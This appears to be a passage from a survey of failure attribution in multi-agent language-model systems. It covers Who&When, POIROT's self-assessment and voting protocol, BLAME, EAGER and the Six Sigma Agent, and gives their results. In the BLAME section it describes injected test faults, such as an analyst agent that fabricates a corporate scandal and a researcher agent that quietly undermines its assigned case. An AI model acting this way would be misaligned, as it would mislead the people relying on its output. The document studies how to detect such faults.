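Suppose the online shop finds that some customers have received two refunds. It can use MAST to name the failure, but to fix the refund feature properly, it must also work out which agent caused the failure and so whether to change the planner, the coder or the checker. This task is called failure attribution.

The agent that produces the wrong result is often not the one that made the mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the error.

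Attributing a failure to its source is also separate from detecting or correcting it. For the most part, the swarm robots that watched their neighbours could only detect faults. Some language-model systems attribute failures without correcting them, and at least one corrects errors without finding their source.

### Who&When and the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test of failure attribution. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams of agents. In each log, three experts marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

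In the refund case, the coder's faulty payment step is a decisive error. The checker's approval is another, because a rejection could have led to a corrected program. The rule assigns the label to the coder's step because the failure began there, but the shop might gain more by improving the checker, which also lets other agents' mistakes through.

The three experts spent 84 hours on the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore offers 289 cases that allow for several expert views of what caused a failure.

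GPT-4o, reading a whole log at once, named the right agent in 51–54% of the logs from automatically designed teams, compared with 29% by chance. It found the exact step in only about 13%, which was worse than guessing. Newer models do somewhat better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a single 2026 model named the right agent in about 62% of all 184 logs. The paper's own method traces which earlier steps each step took information from, and at best it found the right agent in 72% and the exact step in 53%.

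### The five phases of POIROT

An outside evaluator has to take in the whole log and understand every agent's job. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested whether the agents could do better themselves, since each already knows its own role. Their protocol has five phases:

1. **List the components.** A separate language model reads a description of the system and lists everything that could be at fault, including agents, equipment, software and people. For each component, it describes behaviour that would reveal a fault.
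2. **Self-assessment.** Each agent reviews its part of the log and reports its own mistakes, any odd behaviour by others, and its suspects.
3. **Questioning.** The agents read a summary of all the reports and question one another. Each agent can call its model up to eight times.
4. **Private vote.** Each agent writes a 1 for every component it blames and a 0 for the rest.
5. **Combining the votes.** The protocol adds up the votes and names the components with the highest scores.

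The first phase produces a partial FMEA that lists items and a sign of failure for each, but not effects or severity ratings. If the model leaves out a component, that component can't receive any votes.

One of the test systems, RehabTeam, has three agents that plan walking therapy for a child with cerebral palsy. Its list has seven places: the doctor, the chief of rehabilitation, the physiotherapist, the robotic walking platform, the patient, the parent and the communication channels. The vote [1,0,0,1,0,0,0] blames the doctor and the platform. Suppose a sensor on the platform gives a false reading, and the agents vote as follows:

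| Voter | Vote | Components blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | [0,0,0,1,0,0,0] | Platform |
| Chief of rehabilitation | [1,0,0,1,0,0,0] | Doctor and platform |
| Physiotherapist | [0,0,0,0,0,0,0] | None |
| Total | [1,0,0,2,0,0,0] | |

The protocol doesn't count all votes equally. On the theory that agents know their own work best, it gives the most weight to an agent that blames only itself. With N components, and d as the number of places where a vote differs from such a self-accusation, the weight is

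w = 0.25 + ½ × (1 − d/N)

The doctor's vote differs in two places and has a weight of 0.61. The chief's vote differs in three and has a weight of 0.54. The platform therefore scores 1.14 and the doctor 0.54, so the platform still comes first. In all the experiments, replacing these weights with a plain count did not change any result.

The protocol also has to be given the number of components to name. The researchers supplied the true number of faults, which a real team would not have. With the number set to one, the protocol correctly names the platform, but with it set to two, it would also name the doctor, who did nothing wrong.

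### Results on Who&When and BLAME

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used 121 Who&When logs of naturally occurring failures in automatically designed teams of two to four agents. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports 126 such logs in total.

They also built a benchmark, BLAME, by injecting faults into two systems. RehabTeam has five faults, such as a doctor who understates the patient's pain or a parent who presses for more sessions than the treatment plan allows. These faults, alone or combined, make 15 scenarios, each run ten times. TradingAgents uses 12 agents to imitate an investment firm, and three other components could also be at fault. Its six faults include a news analyst that invents a corporate scandal, and each fault has 17 runs. An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right components.

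To find out which phases helped, the researchers had the agents vote at four points: after reading only the log, after assessing themselves, after reading everyone's reports, and after questioning one another. The agents and the single evaluator always used the same model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | Single evaluator | Vote from the log | After own self-assessment | After reading all reports | After questioning |
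|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 32 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 41 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 19 |
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 83 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
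| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 67 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 37 | 67 | 54 | 50 |

Agents that voted immediately after their self-assessment beat the single evaluator in all nine configurations, by 7 to 50 percentage points. The full protocol, with sharing and questioning, beat the single evaluator in eight.

Self-assessment made the votes more selective. When GPT-OSS 20B agents voted directly from the TradingAgents logs, they blamed an average of 7.6 of the 15 components. When they assessed themselves first, the average fell to 0.5, because more than half of the agents blamed nobody. Empty votes don't affect the count, and the remaining votes were almost always right. On the short Who&When logs, self-assessment made no significant difference.

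On BLAME, self-assessment and a vote used about 5 to 23 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the single evaluator, and the full protocol used 9 to 111 times as many. In a TradingAgents case with DeepSeek, the evaluator used about 40,000 tokens, self-assessment and a vote used 583,000, and the full protocol used 3.3 million. The questioning phase used the most tokens and added the least benefit.

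### Why sharing made the agents blame the wrong component

In the TradingAgents sessions, a data feed supplied company results from after the date of the simulated trade. This anomaly was harmless, but most agents mentioned it in their self-assessments. When they voted alone, they usually named whatever they considered most serious, which was mostly the injected fault. After reading that many others had flagged the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that handles company results, they often added that analyst to their votes.

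Suppose the News Analyst is at fault. When the twelve agents vote independently, nine name the News Analyst and two name the Fundamentals Analyst. After they read the reports, the same nine still name the News Analyst, but eleven now name the Fundamentals Analyst. The team therefore settles on the wrong agent, even though every agent that suspected the right one still does.

When DeepSeek agents voted alone, they correctly traced five of the six faults in every run. After they read the reports, their accuracy fell to 6% or less on three of those five faults and stayed at 100% on the other two, in which the Fundamentals Analyst or the Market Analyst really was at fault. The share of sessions in which all twelve agents voted identically rose from 0 to 55%.

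A majority is more reliable than its members only if they tend to make different mistakes. The shared summary created a common-cause failure because one prominent distraction could influence every vote. It also made the result look more trustworthy than it was, since unanimous votes became more common in all nine configurations after sharing, but accuracy rose in only three, by at most 2.5 points.

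Questioning broke up the agreement but did not make the agents' judgments independent again, because the agents picked up still more suspicions from one another. On TradingAgents, accuracy stayed 17 to 35 points below that of independent voting. On RehabTeam, questioning lowered accuracy by another 13 to 16 points.

The problem may arise partly because the summary ended with a list of the components that several agents had flagged. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest dropping that list or asking each agent for a single root cause. They also suggest dividing each vote among the components it names, but this would not change the result in the News Analyst example. A vote split equally between two suspects adds the same amount to each, so the Fundamentals Analyst would still lead by 6.5 votes to 4.5.

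Independent voters can also miss the same faults, especially if they all run the same model. One injected fault made the Bull Researcher, which should argue for an investment, quietly undermine it instead. Even independent voting found this fault in no more than 24% of runs with any model. With GPT-OSS 20B, independent voting gave the right answer in only 1 of the 50 RehabTeam runs in which the parent was at fault.

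### How much better than a single evaluator?

The comparison favours POIROT because only the protocol had access to the number of faults. If the single evaluator named the faulty component and one working component, its answer was wrong. If the agents did the same, the protocol removed the lower-scoring component. This mattered a lot for DeepSeek on TradingAgents, where only 35% of the independent votes were exactly right but the combined answer was right 85% of the time.

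The single evaluator also did unusually badly on Who&When, scoring 31–40%. The older GPT-4o had scored 51–54% on nearly the same logs, about as well as POIROT's independent voters. The figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts and scoring differed, but they make the advantage on natural failures look less certain. A stricter test would give the evaluator the number of faults to find and take a vote over several runs, at the same total cost as the agents.

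The higher scores on BLAME may depend partly on its injected faults. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that injected errors in other benchmarks can leave traces in the wording. One of these benchmarks was Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs made by injecting errors into successful ones (*ReCast*, 2026). In two of its systems, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found 95–100% of the faulty steps.

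Rankings can also change with the kind of failure. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of injected failures but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected failures and 55% of the natural ones. The injected and natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Xu and Gao did not audit BLAME, so we don't know whether its faults leave such traces.

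Every test session contained a failure, and POIROT's instructions tell the agents that one has occurred. The tests therefore don't measure how often the agents would blame one of their team when nothing had failed. False alarms were a serious problem for Millard's robots, and they might also be for a team that ran POIROT after every job.

### EAGER: matching new reasoning to old failures

POIROT starts each investigation from scratch, although a team that does similar work every day may keep failing in the same ways. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) manually sorted the failures of three systems: AutoGen-Code, which writes programs; RCLAgent, which looks for the causes of faults in computer services; and SWE-Agent, which repairs software.

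| Failure | AutoGen-Code | RCLAgent | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code | 48% | 0% | 46% |
| Task split up badly | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Ran out of rounds | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| Missed a critical trace | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Wrong query for measurements | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Looked in the wrong place | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Editing error | 0% | 0% | 26% |

Each system has only three kinds of failure, so a store of past cases could plausibly cover most new ones. But the exact percentages are consistent with samples as small as 29, 19 and 39 failures, which could easily miss rare types.

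EAGER uses its store while the team is running:

1. After an agent finishes a piece of reasoning, EAGER converts the text into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar reasoning gives similar numbers.
2. It compares this list with those from stored failures of individual agents. If one is close enough, the agent reflects on its reasoning and tries again.
3. When all the agents have finished, EAGER compares the team's whole trace with stored team failures. If it finds a match, the team reconsiders how it divided and coordinated the work.

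Ordinary text-matching models were poor at finding similar reasoning, so the researchers trained their own model. They gave the agents reworded versions of the same question and trained it to place the resulting traces close together. This training needs no labelled failures, but it could cause false alarms, because a correct answer to a question the team once got wrong may resemble the earlier failure only because the question is similar.

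Detection had F1 scores between 74% and 86% on the three systems, and diagnosis had scores between 63% and 79%. An F1 score is high only when a method finds most failures and raises few false alarms. Detection took about five seconds.

RCLAgent did slightly better with EAGER. Its first answer was right 30.2% of the time, up from 28.5%, and the right answer was among its first ten 70.0% of the time, up from 68.1%. The researchers called the evaluation preliminary and reported no spread across repeated runs, so gains this small could be partly chance.

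EAGER treats a run with a new kind of failure as healthy if the failure resembles nothing in its store. If a user later marks the answer wrong, an attribution tool analyses the trace, an expert checks the result, and EAGER adds the failure to the store. This improves on the fixed table that Bayanifar's conveyor agents used, but someone still has to experience the first failure and notice it. If the shop's customers don't report their double refunds, that failure never enters the store.

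### Voting out errors with the Six Sigma Agent

Another approach is to have several agents do the same job and keep the most common answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the agent-software company Lyzr, describes a system that breaks a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents. A program groups answers with the same meaning, and the system uses the answer from the largest group. If the agents disagree too much, the system adds more of them, up to 13.

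Suppose each agent is wrong 5% of the time, their errors are independent, and wrong answers always agree with one another. The majority is wrong when at least three of the five agents are:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is 0.12%, about one case in 860. With 13 agents, it falls to about one in a million.

The calculation changes completely if some errors affect every agent at once. Patel and colleagues give a formula for this, where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors and p is the error rate of one agent:

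error of the vote = (1 − ρ) × error if independent + ρ × p

If a fifth of the errors are shared by all five agents, ρ is 0.2 and the vote is wrong 0.8 × 0.12% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1% of the time, more than nine times as often. The researchers reported correlations of 0.42 for a single model, 0.18 when they made its output more varied, and 0.08 for models from different families. Their formula gives these results:

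| Correlation | Five agents | Thirteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.90% |
| 0.20 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Adding more voting agents barely helps when their errors are correlated, because the errors they share remain no matter how many vote. Even at a correlation of 0.08, the lowest reported, voting leaves at least about 4,000 errors per million.

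Patel and colleagues claim an error rate of 3.4 per million, the "Six Sigma" target from manufacturing, and state that their design could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 between agents' errors. But by their own formula, 13 agents could meet the target only if the correlation were below about 0.00005. They also calculated their error rates with a formula that assumes independent errors instead of counting mistakes. A direct test would need about 880,000 steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that the design meets the target.

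Another problem is that the rule for adding agents responds only to disagreement. A wrong majority of four to one has 80% of the votes, above the 60% the system requires, so no more agents join. Even with independent errors, wrong majorities of four or five would pass this check about 30 times per million. If the agents share an error, their vote may be unanimous, making the wrong answer appear especially safe.

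Using different models reduces only one source of shared errors. If the shop's planner leaves out a requirement, five coders built on five different models will all work from the same incomplete instruction. Voting on the plan too would require several planners, and a misleading request from the customer could still affect them all.

Patel and colleagues acknowledged that voting can't correct errors all the agents share. It works better against slips, such as adding up a column wrongly. A split vote can also show people that a step needs attention. In one example, the agents disagreed over how serious a security problem was, which prompted a human review.

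### Which of these systems repairs anything?

| System | Detection | Attribution | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| POIROT | None; someone has to report the failure | Names components after the session | None |
| EAGER | Compares reasoning with stored failures | Identifies an agent, or only the team as a whole | Has the agent or the team try again |
| Six Sigma Agent | Notices disagreement | None | Replaces a minority's wrong answer with the majority's |

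POIROT does not repair the failures it diagnoses. If the shop used it, the agents might correctly identify the coder as the source of the failure, but someone would still have to change the program and recover the money. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues hope to adapt POIROT to work during a session, so that a rehabilitation team could identify a fault before it affects the patient.

EAGER tries to correct the work in progress, but the same agents retry it and may repeat the mistake. The Six Sigma Agent keeps a wrong answer from reaching the next step if enough other agents answer correctly, but it doesn't change the agent that made the mistake, which may repeat it later.

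Attribution can also improve agents' later performance. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable skills for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual analysis.

An automatic repair based on a wrong diagnosis could break an agent that was working correctly. On the natural failures in Who&When, POIROT's independent voters gave the wrong answer about half the time. Before keeping a change to the blamed agent, a team should at least rerun the failed job and some jobs that succeeded before the change.
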